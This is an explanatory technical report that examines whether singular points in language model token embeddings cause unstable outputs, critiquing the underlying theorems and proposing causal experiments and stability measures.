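# Causal experiments testing whether geometric singular points drive language model behaviour

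## Singular points in a token embedding and the claim about behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Software called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments such as "ember" or "ly", punctuation marks or single characters. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, with 50,257 in OpenAI's early model GPT-2 and about 32,000 in Mistral's open model Mistral7B. For each token, the model stores a vector called the token embedding, which has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Mistral7B. These vectors are the rows of the embedding table, and training sets their values along with the rest of the model's weights.

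The model looks up the embedding row for each token in the prompt and places it at that token's position. This row is the starting value of a running vector called the residual stream. At each position, every layer computes an update from the running vector there and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds it back. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary entry, and the scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution. The model then draws the next token at random from this distribution, adds it to the prompt, and repeats the process. Everything before the draw is deterministic, so the same prompt always gives the same distribution.

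The rows of the embedding table are points in a space of 768 or 4,096 dimensions. Some mathematicians suspect that the shape these points form affects a model's behaviour. They expect the model to respond less predictably to prompts containing a token if the shape is irregular around that token.

### Smooth shapes and where smoothness fails

A manifold is a shape that looks flat when viewed closely enough. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold because a small patch of it is nearly a flat disc, and a loop of wire is a one-dimensional one. A smooth manifold also has no creases or sharp points. A singular point is a point where a shape doesn't look flat and smooth however far one zooms in. For example, where two straight lines cross, every close-up shows an X, which no bending can turn into a single line, while a close-up anywhere else on the lines shows just one line. A cusp is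 a sharp tip, like the end of a thorn. A pinch is a point to which a surface narrows, as between two sausages in a string, and removing it cuts the surrounding surface in two.

A finite set of tokens has none of these features, because separate points cannot cross or pinch. The features belong to a continuous shape from which the tokens are assumed to be sampled. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) call this shape the token subspace, or T, in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*. They presented the paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, but the figures below come from the preprint.

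Local dimension is the main way to describe the shape of T. It measures how fast the number of tokens within a distance r of a given token grows as r increases. When r doubles, the count doubles on a line, quadruples on a sheet, and grows eightfold in a solid. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the count follows a straight line whose slope is the local dimension. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but the dimension of embedding tables appears to vary. For Mistral7B at small distances, Robinson and colleagues put the median at 48, with a quarter of tokens at 9 or below and a quarter at 220 or above. Lee et al. (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, also found a range of dimensions using their own measure, and report that tokens with lower values often sit in clusters of related meaning. Varying dimension is an imperfect sign of singular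 points. At the exact point where two lines cross, for example, the count still doubles when r doubles, so the slope is 1, as on either line alone.

Reach measures how tightly a shape bends or folds back on itself. It is the largest distance within which every point has a unique closest point on the shape. A circle of radius 5 has reach 5, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. Two crossing lines have reach zero, because points arbitrarily near the crossing can be equally close to both lines. Small reach allows high curvature, and with a finite sample a very tight bend is hard to tell from a true corner. This report therefore uses "singular token" to mean a token at which a stated statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the neighbourhood is smooth and gently curved. The rejection may reflect a true singularity, high curvature or a false positive.

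In the preprint's plot of the neighbourhood of "ember" in Mistral7B, Robinson and colleagues label "ember" and "P" as putative cusps and ":" and "ly" as putative pinch points. These labels are uncertain because the plot reduces 4,096 dimensions to three, which can create crossings and tips that the original shape lacks. Of the four tokens, only "ember" appears in the preprint's list of Mistral7B tokens for which the manifold hypothesis is rejected.

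The word "singular" has other meanings in the same field, which are easy to confuse in a literature search. Singular values and singular vectors come from linear algebra and describe how strongly a matrix stretches space and in which directions. Every matrix has them, so the embedding table would have them even if its points formed a perfectly smooth cloud. "Singular defects" are abnormally large vectors that appear inside vision and language transformers during computation and align with a leading singular vector of the network's layers. A singular point in T is a feature of the stored table and exists before any computation starts. Singular learning theory also concerns singular points, but in the space of a network's possible weights.

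### The claim

Robinson and colleagues state the claim about behaviour in one sentence of the abstract, which is the same in the preprint and the NeurIPS proceedings. They write that if two prompts have the same meaning but one contains a token that the test flags, "the response to that prompt will likely exhibit less stability than the other". They make a stronger claim in the body of the preprint, that behaviour near certain tokens "will be highly unstable". On the conference poster they make a weaker one, that irregular tokens "may result in instabilities in LLM output" and that small changes in a prompt may produce large changes in the response.

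The meaning of "stability" also shifts. The abstract compares two wordings of one request. The preprint further predicts highly variable outputs when someone sends the same prompt to the same model repeatedly, and dissimilar outputs when the prompt goes to different models. One of these predictions can hold while another fails. With a fixed prompt, a model's next-token distribution is fixed, so all variation between repeats comes from the random draws, and a singular token could increase it only by leading to flatter distributions. It is far from obvious that some of the listed tokens would do this. For example, the fragment "carboh" is flagged for Pythia6.9B, an open research model. If the model has learned that fragment at all, the distribution after it should be narrow, because very few continuations are plausible.

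Robinson and colleagues do not measure any of this. In their discussion section, they leave the effect of irregular tokens on the variability of responses to future experiments. For regions of high curvature, they cite a numerical analysis textbook on the instability of interpolation and extrapolation. This has little relevance here, because a model processing a prompt looks up stored rows and does not interpolate between them. The claim therefore depends mainly on two mathematical results. Lemma 1 is meant to show that longer prompts do not smooth the singular points away, and Theorem 2 is meant to show that the singular points reach the output.

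### Lemma 1 and longer prompts

A prompt of w tokens is a point in T^w, the product of w copies of T. Even if T is not a manifold, T^w might be one for some prompt lengths, but not for two consecutive lengths. This follows from Lemma 1, which shows that if X and X × Y are both manifolds, then Y is too. With X = T^(w−1) and Y = T, if T^(w−1) and T^w were both manifolds, T would have to be one as well. The paper therefore concludes that context does not "persistently" resolve singularities.

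The lemma is false as stated, for an arbitrary topological space Y. The standard counterexample is the dogbone space, which R. H. Bing constructed in the 1950s. It is not a manifold, but its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. The preprint's proof calls the projection from X × Y onto Y a surjective submersion. A submersion is by definition a map between smooth manifolds, so the proof assumes that Y is a manifold, which is what it sets out to show. The corollary about prompt lengths is also in doubt. If any power of the dogbone space were a manifold, every higher power would be one too, because each further factor could be combined with a line from the manifold part to give flat space. Context would then resolve the singularity at that prompt length and every longer one.

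The lemma does hold for smooth manifolds. Suppose X × Y is a smooth surface inside the latent space, the space in which the model's vectors live. Replacing the first entry of every pair with one fixed point of X, while leaving the second entry alone, defines a smooth map from the surface into itself. Applying this map twice has the same effect as applying it once. By a standard theorem in differential topology, the image of such a map is a smooth manifold, and here the image is a copy of Y. The argument doesn't assume that X is a manifold, so it proves a stronger result than Robinson and colleagues sought. If T is not smooth, T^w is not smooth at any length, and the exemption for alternate lengths is no longer needed. The smooth version also suits the pictures, because a curve with a cusp is singular only in the smooth sense and can be straightened into a line topologically.

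So the repaired lemma holds, but it covers less than the word "context" suggests. T^w consists of tokens that the model has embedded one by one, as the preprint cautions in a footnote. When people say that context disambiguates a word, they mean that the layers mix information between positions, so the residual stream at "monitor" differs between a sentence about screens and one about supervision. Lemma 1 does not involve this mixing, which happens inside the transformer, the part that Theorem 2 addresses.

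### Theorem 2 and the path to the output

Theorem 2 assumes that T lies inside a smooth bounding manifold of dimension d. The model reads a window of w tokens and has a latent space of dimension ℓ, and m is the number of output tokens collected. If m > 2wd/ℓ and w ≥ m, then for a generic set of transformers, the map from T^w to the output is a topological embedding. The output then contains a copy of T^w that may be bent or stretched, but not torn or glued to itself, so any crossing or pinch in T^w is also in the copy.

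The first condition is a count of degrees of freedom. For Mistral7B, d = 48 and w = 4,096, so a full window has 4,096 × 48 = 196,608 degrees of freedom. A generic map needs more than twice as many output numbers as a shape has dimensions to copy the shape without accidental self-crossings, which here means more than 393,216. Each output token provides ℓ = 4,096 numbers, so 96 tokens give exactly 393,216 and 97 are needed. Since 97 is well below 4,096, the second condition also holds.

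| Model | ℓ | w | d, small distances | m needed | d, larger distances | m needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 1,024 | 389 | 1,038 (fails) | 14 | 38 |
| Llemma7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,193 (fails) | 11 | 23 |
| Mistral7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 48 | 97 | 6 | 13 |
| Pythia6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 108 | 217 | 5 | 11 |

A suitable m exists whenever 2d < ℓ. GPT-2 and Llemma7B, a model for mathematics, do not meet this condition with the small-distance estimates of d, which are too large.

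The values of d are medians over tokens, which is odd because the bounding manifold has to contain all of T. The choice is fairly harmless for Mistral7B, because using the upper quartile of 220 would raise m to 441, which is still far inside the window.

The step from the inequality to a real model is more doubtful. The proof of Theorem 2 relies on a theorem in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025) that fixes every token in the window except the last. The preprint's only support for the general case is a one-sentence remark that one can easily enlarge the dimension of the bounding manifold. But the original theorem places that manifold inside the latent space of a single token, which has 4,096 dimensions for Mistral7B, so a manifold of 196,608 dimensions would not fit. A theorem for whole windows may well be true, since the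 dimension count is the usual one for results of this kind, but it needs its own proof.

The output in the theorem is a set of smoothly varying measurements, such as the probabilities at each output position, rather than the text that a user reads. Sampled text is discrete and random, so no continuous shape embeds in it. The count above also assumes at least 4,096 independent measurements per position. With only the top three probabilities at each position, Mistral7B would need more than 131,072 output tokens for a full window of input, and the second condition would fail.

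In the structured-prompts paper, Robinson and colleagues prove their result for "generic" smooth functions, meaning those in a residual subset of all smooth functions, which is large in a topological sense. The functions that a transformer architecture can compute form a thin family within all smooth functions, so a residual subset may contain none of them. The preprint's "Yes" for Mistral7B means that the dimensions satisfy the inequalities. Neither paper checks whether the trained network belongs to the generic set.

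The poster goes further, claiming Theorem 2 shows that fine-tuning (additional training of a finished model) does not resolve the instabilities either. That follows, at most, for fine-tuning that leaves the embedding table unchanged, because fine-tuning that updates every weight changes the table and therefore T.

### From a preserved shape to an unstable response

If all its conditions hold, the theorem implies that the space of outputs contains a faithful copy of the prompt space, but not that the outputs are unstable. For example, shrinking a drawing of two crossing lines to a thousandth of its size is an embedding, and it preserves the crossing even though every distance is now tiny. A model that worked like this would carry each singular point of T to its output, yet barely react when one token replaced another. Outputs can also be erratic without any singular points, as when a very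 steep function is applied to a straight line.

Let f be the function from token vectors to next-token distributions. Its steepness determines how far the output moves when the input moves. In the theorem, f is smooth on the whole latent space, including at the singular points of T. On any bounded region its steepness is therefore at most some constant L, so two inputs a distance δ apart give outputs at most Lδ apart. Nothing in Lemma 1 or Theorem 2 implies that f is steeper at a singular token than at an ordinary one.

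The experiment in the structured-prompts paper fits this reading better than the instability reading. Robinson and colleagues gave Llemma7B each of its 32,016 tokens as a query and recorded the three highest probabilities at each of 30 response positions. From those 90 numbers per token, they estimated local dimensions that agreed closely with the larger-distance dimensions in the embedding table, so the responses do reflect the table's shape. They concluded that tokens near each other produce similar responses, but they did not compare how variable the responses were at singular tokens and at other tokens.

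An extra premise about f would repair the argument. At a crossing, two tokens can be close together but lie on different branches of T and have different uses in the language. If the model has learned to treat them differently, f must change a lot over a short distance, so the model would be sensitive around that point. This is a reasonable conjecture about trained networks and the most charitable reading of the claim, but no theorem about T can establish it because it concerns f. It is also only loosely relevant to changes of wording, which move the input from one stored row to another in a single jump. In GPT-2, the irregularities that the preprint illustrates around "$" and "¢" lie at distances of about 3.8 to 4.0 from the token. Over a jump of that size, the steepness of f at the starting point may be a poor predictor of the output.

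## What has been observed and which causal claims it leaves open

The best-known studies that connect singular points with meaning or behaviour are observational. They compute the shape of a set of points and report that it is associated with another variable. In one study that variable is the number of meanings a word has, and in two others it is the situation in a video game. None of the studies below measures the stability of a language model's responses, and none changes the shape to test whether behaviour changes as a result.

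### Word senses

The idea that singular points are related to meaning goes back to Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*. Their example is "mole", whose vector should lie near both "birthmark" and "counterspy", even though those two words should be far apart. They imagine a smooth space in which every meaning has its own point, then glue together the points that belong to the same word. A word with several meanings becomes a pinch point, where separate pieces of the space meet, one for each meaning.

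Their measure, topological polysemy, estimates how far the neighbourhood of a word vector splits into separate clusters. They scale all word vectors to length one, take the n nearest neighbours of a word, and replace each neighbour with its direction from the word. They then grow a ball around each direction and record the radii at which separate clusters merge. The score is proportional to the sum of these radii, so it is high when the neighbours lie in widely separated directions.

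Jakubowski and colleagues applied the measure to vectors from fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, trained on 65 million words of text. For 100 nouns and verbs whose meanings people had counted, the score correlated with the count at 0.424 with 50 neighbours, 0.333 with 100 and practically zero with 10. For the 62,049 words that have an entry in the dictionary database WordNet, the correlation with 50 neighbours was only 0.085. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relation accounts for 18% of the variation in the small sample and less than 1% in the large one. They attribute the drop to WordNet's very fine distinctions and to poor vectors for words outside the test set. Both explanations are plausible, but 0.424 is also the best result among the neighbourhood sizes they tried.

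The paper reports almost no correlation (−0.006) between the score and a word's frequency, and concludes that the score measures polysemy and not frequency. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because word counts are so skewed that a few very common words can hide a relation among the rest.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. Jakubowski and colleagues chose fixed vectors because they expected the effect to be weaker in models that compute a new vector for each context. Their score also ignores the lengths of vectors, whereas the test by Robinson and colleagues uses raw distances, so the two methods may flag different tokens. Robinson and colleagues point to homonyms among their flagged tokens, such as "affect", "monitor" and "wins". But they do not say how many unflagged tokens are homonyms, and many common English words are both nouns and verbs.

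### Networks that play games

*Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (Curry, Lagasse and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to behaviour because its network makes decisions. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer to play a game in which an agent collects two coins while avoiding moving spotlights. Each token is a whole screenshot, and the network computes its vector from the image instead of looking it up in a table. The researchers recorded 250 games of about 18 steps each, yielding around 4,500 vectors, and estimated the local dimension at each vector from its 50th to 90th nearest neighbours.

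Nearly all values of the local dimension lay between 6 and 21. In samples of 20 screenshots from each of four ranges, low values occurred at the start of a game or when there were few spotlights, and high values occurred when there were many. Curry and colleagues then followed the local dimension through two games. In both, it spiked around the time the agent collected a coin, and it also rose when the agent seemed undecided between fetching a coin and dodging a spotlight. They suggest that the local dimension is linked to the uncertainty of the policy, the rule by which the network assigns probabilities to actions.

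They judged this link by eye from the two games. A policy's uncertainty is easy to compute from its action probabilities, so a correlation over all 4,500 screenshots would have been a much stronger test. Even a strong correlation would have an obvious alternative explanation. A screen with four moving spotlights can vary in more ways than an empty one, so its vector has neighbours in more directions, which raises the local dimension. The crowded screen also makes the decision harder.

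Curry and Speranzon (2026), in *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, trained a similar network on games with a different kind of reward, which depends on how well the agent meets a requirement written in signal temporal logic. This is a formal language for requirements such as "be in the green square at some point between steps 92 and 165". A marker on the screen is filled in while the requirement is active. They collected 48,500 vectors, about 7,600 of them distinct, from 250 games of 194 steps each. In a three-dimensional plot, the vectors resemble an hourglass, with those from screens with filled markers on one side and those from screens with empty markers on the other. HADES, a separate statistical test for singular points, flagged points mainly around the neck. Curry and Speranzon interpret the neck as a bottleneck the agent has to pass through to win.

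The evidence that singular points exist is better here than in the earlier game because it includes a formal test. But Curry and Speranzon do not measure whether the agent acts less predictably at the neck, so the evidence about behaviour is no better. In a second game, which adds a red square to avoid, HADES ran out of memory, and they call their claim weaker. They also confirm that slopes can miss a singular point. On a toy shape made of a room with a corridor attached, the estimated slope is close to 2 both at the junction and in the middle of the room.

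One observation on language models weighs indirectly against the instability claim. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) corrupted 1,000 sentences with typos and missing words and measured how far the next-token distributions of 18 models moved. The models differed widely in how evenly their internal vectors spread over all directions, but these differences did not track how robust their outputs were. The finding does not refute the instability claim, because evenness of spread in the middle layers is very different from singularity in the embedding table. It does show that models can differ in internal geometry without a corresponding difference in their outputs.

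The instability claim has started to circulate as an established finding. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI*, a guide for mathematicians, Carbone (2025) summarises the work of Robinson and colleagues and states that a language model is unstable near singularities, which leads to incoherent reasoning. She adds that this may be one cause of hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Neither she nor the preprint she cites reports an experiment on the point, so her guide adds no evidence to the original conjecture. She also writes that the singularities correspond to words with several meanings, for which she cites the fastText study.

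### Interventions and fat hands

A barometer falls as a storm approaches, but pushing its needle down does not bring rain. The philosopher James Woodward bases his account of causation on this contrast in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while the background stays the same. The intervention must set X regardless of X's usual causes, have no effect on Y except through X, and be uncorrelated with other causes of Y.

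An intervention that changes several things at once is called fat-handed. Suppose someone tests whether a pill's colour matters by replacing a red pill with a blue one that also contains a different drug. If the patient recovers faster, the cause may be the drug rather than the colour.

The most natural experiment on singular tokens confounds singularity with other properties of the embedding. A researcher takes a token that a test flags as singular, moves its embedding row until the test no longer flags it, and checks whether the model's responses change. But the move also changes the row's length and direction, so the first layer receives a different vector from the one it received in training. The responses will almost certainly change, and they would probably change even if the test still flagged the token after the move.

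Singularity is a property of how the rows are arranged, so an experimenter cannot add or remove it without moving some of them, but can choose which rows to move.

### The argument from absent neighbours

Let e(v) be the embedding row of token v, and let θ stand for all the model's other weights. In an untied model, θ includes the separate table that scores output tokens. For a prompt of k tokens t₁, …, tₖ, the next-token distribution is

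p = F(e(t₁), …, e(tₖ); θ).

The only rows in this formula are those of the tokens in the prompt. The geometric test at v relies on the distances from e(v) to the other rows in the table:

S(v) = G(‖e(v) − e(j)‖ for every other token j).

If a prompt contains v but none of v's neighbours in the table, moving those neighbours' rows can change S(v) but changes none of the inputs to F, so p stays exactly the same.

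The following construction shows that such moves can remove a flag. Suppose the test uses the N nearest neighbours of v, and the farthest of them is at distance R. The i-th nearest neighbour can be moved directly towards or away from v until its distance from v is R × (i/N)^(1/d), for some chosen d. The number of neighbours within distance r is then N × (r/R)^d, up to rounding. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope d, as on a flat shape of dimension d. With 64 neighbours and d = 6, for example, the nearest neighbour ends up at half the distance of the farthest. Using one value of d for the near neighbours and a very different value for the far ones puts a kink in the line, which can make an ordinary token singular.

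The result is two versions of a model that give identical outputs for the prompt, although v is singular in one and regular in the other. The edit is not fat-handed, because it changes the geometry around v and nothing else that could affect the output. On Woodward's account, the singularity of v therefore does not cause the output when an untied model runs. This argument covers three of the four models that Robinson and colleagues tested (Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B), but not GPT-2, which is tied.

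Quemy (2026) found in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* that the geometry of a GPT-2 token depends heavily on rows other than its own. Excluding the shortest tenth of the rows lowered the estimated dimension of 93.5% of the remaining tokens, whose own rows had not changed. Quemy also ran the released test of Robinson and colleagues on 4,000 tokens before and after the removal. The median dimension at small distances fell from 507 to 41, but the number of flagged tokens only went from 3 to 2. Removing short rows can therefore greatly change the dimension estimates while leaving the flags almost unchanged. Changing a particular flag takes a targeted edit such as the construction above.

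The outputs are identical for the first next-token distribution and for every continuation that avoids the moved neighbours of v. If the model generates one of those neighbours, that token's new row enters the computation from then on and changes the output, whatever the shape around v.

The argument also applies to comparing two wordings, which is the version of the claim in the preprint's abstract. If the second wording replaces v with a synonym u, the row of u must stay fixed because the model looks it up. But the test counts many neighbours, and an experimenter can still move the others, which changes the flag without changing the difference between the two responses.

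A trained model contains nothing of the continuous shape T except its rows and weights, and only the weights and the rows in the prompt affect the output. This undermines the defence that the singular point belongs to T rather than to the rows sampled from it, and that moving rows therefore makes the test misleading without changing T. If T instead means the shape that training tends to produce, the claim is about training. That claim may well be true, and this argument does not address it.

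### Claims that survive

In an untied model, properties of the training text, such as how often a token occurs and how many senses it has, influence the token's own row, its neighbours' rows and the network weights. The token's row and its neighbours' rows determine the flag. The output depends on the token's row, the network weights and the rest of the prompt. The flag does not affect the output, but the two can still be correlated because both depend on the token's row and on other parameters shaped by the same training.

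A tied model has one more causal path, from the neighbours' rows to the output. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for the score of token t, ⟨w(t), h⟩ + b(t), where h is the final vector, the angle brackets denote the dot product and b(t) is a constant. In a tied model, w(t) is the embedding row e(t), so moving an absent neighbour's row by Δ changes that neighbour's score by ⟨Δ, h⟩. The probabilities of all other tokens also shift, because probabilities must add up to one.

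This means that the surroundings of a token v can affect how it ranks as a candidate for the next token. Ignoring constants, the difference between the scores of v and a neighbour u is ⟨e(v) − e(u), h⟩, which is at most the distance between their rows times the length of h. Close neighbours therefore get similar scores, and a small change in h can reverse their order. The original claim, however, is about v in the prompt. The effect also depends on how crowded the surroundings are, and a smooth region can be just as crowded as a singular one. Even in a tied model, moving a neighbour at right angles to h leaves its score for that prompt unchanged. GPT-2's vectors have 768 dimensions, so a single move can be at right angles to the final vectors of several hundred prompts.

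Another possibility is that singular tokens mark places where the network responds sharply, as in the conjecture about crossings. The closeness of two tokens with different uses would make the network steep there, and might also produce the irregular shape that the test detects. The singularity would then indicate the steepness without causing it. Moving the neighbours would stop the test from flagging the token but leave the network as steep as before. The arrangement of rows early in training may also have helped to make the network steep, but only retraining experiments could show this.

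The steepness belongs to the map from vectors to outputs, and a map has singular points of its own. Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, study points of this kind. They treat attention, the operation that mixes in information from earlier positions, as a rule that generates each vector from its context plus random noise. In the simplest case, with vectors of a single number, the rule has a margin of

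m = 1 − a × Var

at each position. Here a is a product of learned weights, and Var is the variance of the values at earlier positions, weighted by how much attention each receives. As m approaches zero, a tiny change in the noise produces a large change in the vector. They call the position with the smallest margin in a sequence a support token.

A support token is therefore a position in a particular text, whereas a singular token is an entry in the vocabulary. The same word can be a support token in one sentence and not in the next, even though its embedding is the same in both. To test their theory, Agarwal and colleagues trained small models of about 27.5 million parameters with and without a penalty for small margins. They then added random noise to the token embeddings and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. On clean Wikipedia text, the ordinary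 model and the model with the penalty had almost the same perplexity (15.53 and 15.57). The strongest noise multiplied perplexity by 776 in the ordinary model and by 365 in the model with the penalty.

This is an intervention on training, and it suggests that the conditioning of a map can matter for robustness. But it compares whole models, so it does not show that noise does the most harm at the support tokens. It also does not show that standard transformers contain such points. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the margin term vanishes in layers that compute their attention from the previous layer, as ordinary layers do. The effect comes from one extra attention stage that they use in training.

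The most ordinary explanation is that a common cause in training produces both the odd geometry and the odd behaviour. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) summarises how this works for glitch tokens. They occur often enough in the text used to build the tokenizer to enter the vocabulary, but too rarely in the model's training text to acquire a useful embedding. Their embedding rows end up isolated, and the model behaves erratically when they appear in a prompt. Here the common cause is the tokens' rarity in the training text. Quemy hypothesises that this happens more in untied models, because training updates an untied row only when its token occurs.

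Polysemy could play the same role. A word with several senses may have neighbours in several regions of the table, as in the "mole" example, and may also allow more continuations. Paraphrasing it with a less ambiguous word changes the prompt's meaning, so we should expect a different response. Word fragments are another candidate, since many flagged tokens are fragments. Fragments appear when the tokenizer splits a word, often an unusual one, and unusual words may be harder for the model regardless of the table's shape.

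These explanations predict different results for two kinds of study. One compares flagged tokens with unflagged tokens of similar frequency, number of senses and type. The other moves absent neighbours until the flag disappears.

| Claim | Flagged tokens against matched tokens | Moving absent neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity acts directly | Flagged tokens less stable | Instability disappears, which is impossible in an untied model |
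| Neighbours act through output scoring | Difference mainly where the flagged token is a likely next token | Output changes in a tied model only |
| Singularity marks a steep response | Flagged tokens less stable | Flag disappears, instability stays |
| Training causes both | Difference shrinks towards zero | Flag disappears, instability stays |

In an untied model, the result of moving neighbours is known in advance, so the experiment mainly checks that the code works. The comparison with matched tokens is more informative because it can distinguish a marker of steepness from a common cause, although these two explanations overlap. If the network is steep at rare tokens because they are rare, matching on frequency will remove the difference even though the flag marked steep places.

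If singular points reliably mark risky prompts, people could use them to avoid those prompts, whatever the underlying cause. But smoothing a model's embedding table would make the model more stable only if the geometry itself affects its behaviour.

### What to measure

A study has to say which kind of stability it measures. Output divergence compares two next-token distributions p and q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

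KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are equal, but it depends on their order and becomes infinite if q rules out a token that p allows. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence lies between 0 and log 2, or about 0.693 with natural logarithms. Tao and colleagues use it for their 18 models and report 1 − JS as the agreement that remains after corruption.

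An experiment that nudges a token's row also has to account for the size of the nudge. For a small nudge δ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence grows with the squared length of δ, so doubling the nudge roughly quadruples the divergence. Dividing the divergence by this squared length gives a measure of local steepness that can be compared between tokens. Local steepness is a poor guide for jumps between stored rows, so for those it is better to report the divergence together with the distance.

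Top-1 agreement is the share of prompts for which the most likely next token stays the same. It is easy to understand, but it can overstate or understate how much a model's output has changed. Suppose a model chooses between "yes" and "no", and a new wording moves the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.4. The top answer flips, although the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.020. If the probability instead falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the top answer stays the same, but the divergence is 0.119, about six times as large. Reporting both measures helps readers avoid mistaking a flip between nearly tied answers for a large instability.

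Answer agreement across paraphrases comes closest to the claim in the abstract. A researcher writes k versions of a question, lets the model answer each by always choosing the most likely token, and counts how many pairs of answers match:

agreement = (number of matching pairs) / (k(k − 1)/2).

If four of five answers are the same, 6 of the 10 pairs match and the agreement is 0.6. Agreement measures consistency, not accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer five times. People also need to check the paraphrases, because a change of meaning would look like instability.

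Typos are a poor substitute for paraphrases, because changing one character often makes the tokenizer split the word differently. Tao and colleagues found that a single character edit changes about 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, whereas deleting a word changes 1.0 to 1.7. A typo in "ember" could therefore remove the token under study. Tao and colleagues did not test paraphrases, so their results provide little evidence about this outcome.

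Variation across repeated samples is a separate matter. A researcher sends the same prompt many times and records how much the responses differ. For the next token there is no need to draw any samples, because the probability that two draws differ is 1 − Σ pᵢ². A related measure is the entropy,

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the distribution becomes flatter. Both describe a single distribution. *SALMAN* (2025), a method for ranking how robust a model is to changes in its inputs, keeps sampling variation out by comparing internal vectors instead of sampled text.

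A model can show sampling variation without being sensitive to input, or the reverse. One model might give "yes" and "no" equal probability under both of two wordings, so its answers vary between draws but the wording has no effect. Another might always answer "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other, which makes it as sensitive to the wording as a model can be, even though its answer never changes when a prompt is repeated. A user who tried both wordings many times, equally often, would see about half "yes" and half "no" from either model.

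An exact identity separates the two sources of variation. If someone picks one of two wordings at random and then draws a next token, the entropy of the result is

H(m) = ½ (H(p) + H(q)) + JS(p, q).

The average entropy on the right is the variation from sampling, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the variation from the wording. In the example, the total is log 2 for both models, but it comes entirely from sampling in the undecided model and entirely from the wording in the other. Robinson and colleagues' prediction about repeated queries concerns the entropy term, and their prediction about equivalent prompts concerns the divergence.

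## Finding the singular tokens and checking the label

Comparing flagged tokens with matched ones is useful only if the flags are accurate. The published flags come from a test by Robinson and colleagues, which gives every token in a vocabulary a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the token's neighbourhood were smooth and gently curved. They reject that hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.001. With tens of thousands of tokens per model, some will fall below that threshold by chance, and we would learn nothing about singular points from experimenting on them.

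### From distances to a flag

The test starts by computing the distance between every pair of embedding rows. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, this gives a matrix of about 2.5 billion numbers, or 20 gigabytes. Robinson and colleagues needed about 12 hours per model on a desktop processor, almost all of it to compute the distances.

From these distances, the test estimates each token's local dimension over a range of radii. If N₁ neighbours lie within r₁ and N₂ within r₂, the slope on logarithmic axes is

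slope = log(N₂/N₁) / log(r₂/r₁).

The test then checks for a change of slope at a smaller and at a larger radius. A significant change in either direction rejects the manifold hypothesis, because a manifold without edges has one dimension and therefore one slope. A significant increase in slope also rejects the weaker fibre bundle hypothesis.

A fibre bundle combines a large-scale shape, the base, with a small-scale one, the fibre. In a long, narrow strip of paper, for example, the length is the base and the width is the fibre. If a disc of radius r is drawn in the middle of the strip, its area on the paper grows with the square of r while the disc fits inside the strip, and roughly in proportion to r once it sticks out on both sides. The slope therefore falls from 2 to 1. Theorem 1 of the preprint generalises this to all fibre bundles, in which the slope can fall as r increases but cannot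 rise. The strip passes the fibre bundle test but fails the manifold test because it has edges.

For the GPT-2 token "#", Robinson and colleagues find a straight line with a slope of about 53. At that slope, the count doubles whenever the radius grows by 1.3%, and it rises from 10 to 1,000 as the radius grows from about 3.67 to 4.00. These ranges fit the axes on their poster, which run from 3.6 to 4.0 for the radius and from 10 to 1,000 for the count.

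The token "$" has slope changes at radii of 3.8 and 4.0. The following counts are invented to show how the test treats such a token.

| Radius | Neighbours within it | Slope since the previous radius |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 10 | |
| 3.8 | 40 | 52 |
| 4.0 | 120 | 21 |
| 4.1 | 480 | 56 |

The fall from 52 to 21 would count against the manifold hypothesis, and the rise from 21 to 56 would count against the fibre bundle hypothesis as well. The real changes for "$" have p-values above 0.001, so the token does not appear in the published lists. Robinson and colleagues chose it only as an illustration.

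### What a flag can mean

A flag does not show that the token itself sits on a singular point. Take two long lines that cross at right angles, with tokens spread evenly along both, and a token on one line at distance 1 from the crossing. The length of line within distance r of this token is 2r as long as r is below 1. Beyond that, the second line comes into range and the length becomes

2r + 2√(r² − 1).

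Between r = 1 and r = 1.25 the length doubles from 2 to 4, giving a slope of 3.1. The slope then falls back towards 1. A token exactly on the crossing has a slope of 1 at every radius, so a slope test can miss it while flagging the tokens around it.

Two parallel lines at distance 1 give a token on either line exactly the same formula as the crossing lines do, although parallel lines never meet and contain no singular point. The counts are therefore not enough to distinguish the two shapes, and the test excludes the parallel lines only by assuming a reach. The parallel lines have a reach of 0.5, half the gap between them, so a slope change at r = 1 counts against smoothness only if the true shape should have a reach above 1. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting the plots of a random sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that the true value may be smaller. If it is, a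 flag may only mean that the shape bends or folds back more tightly than they assumed.

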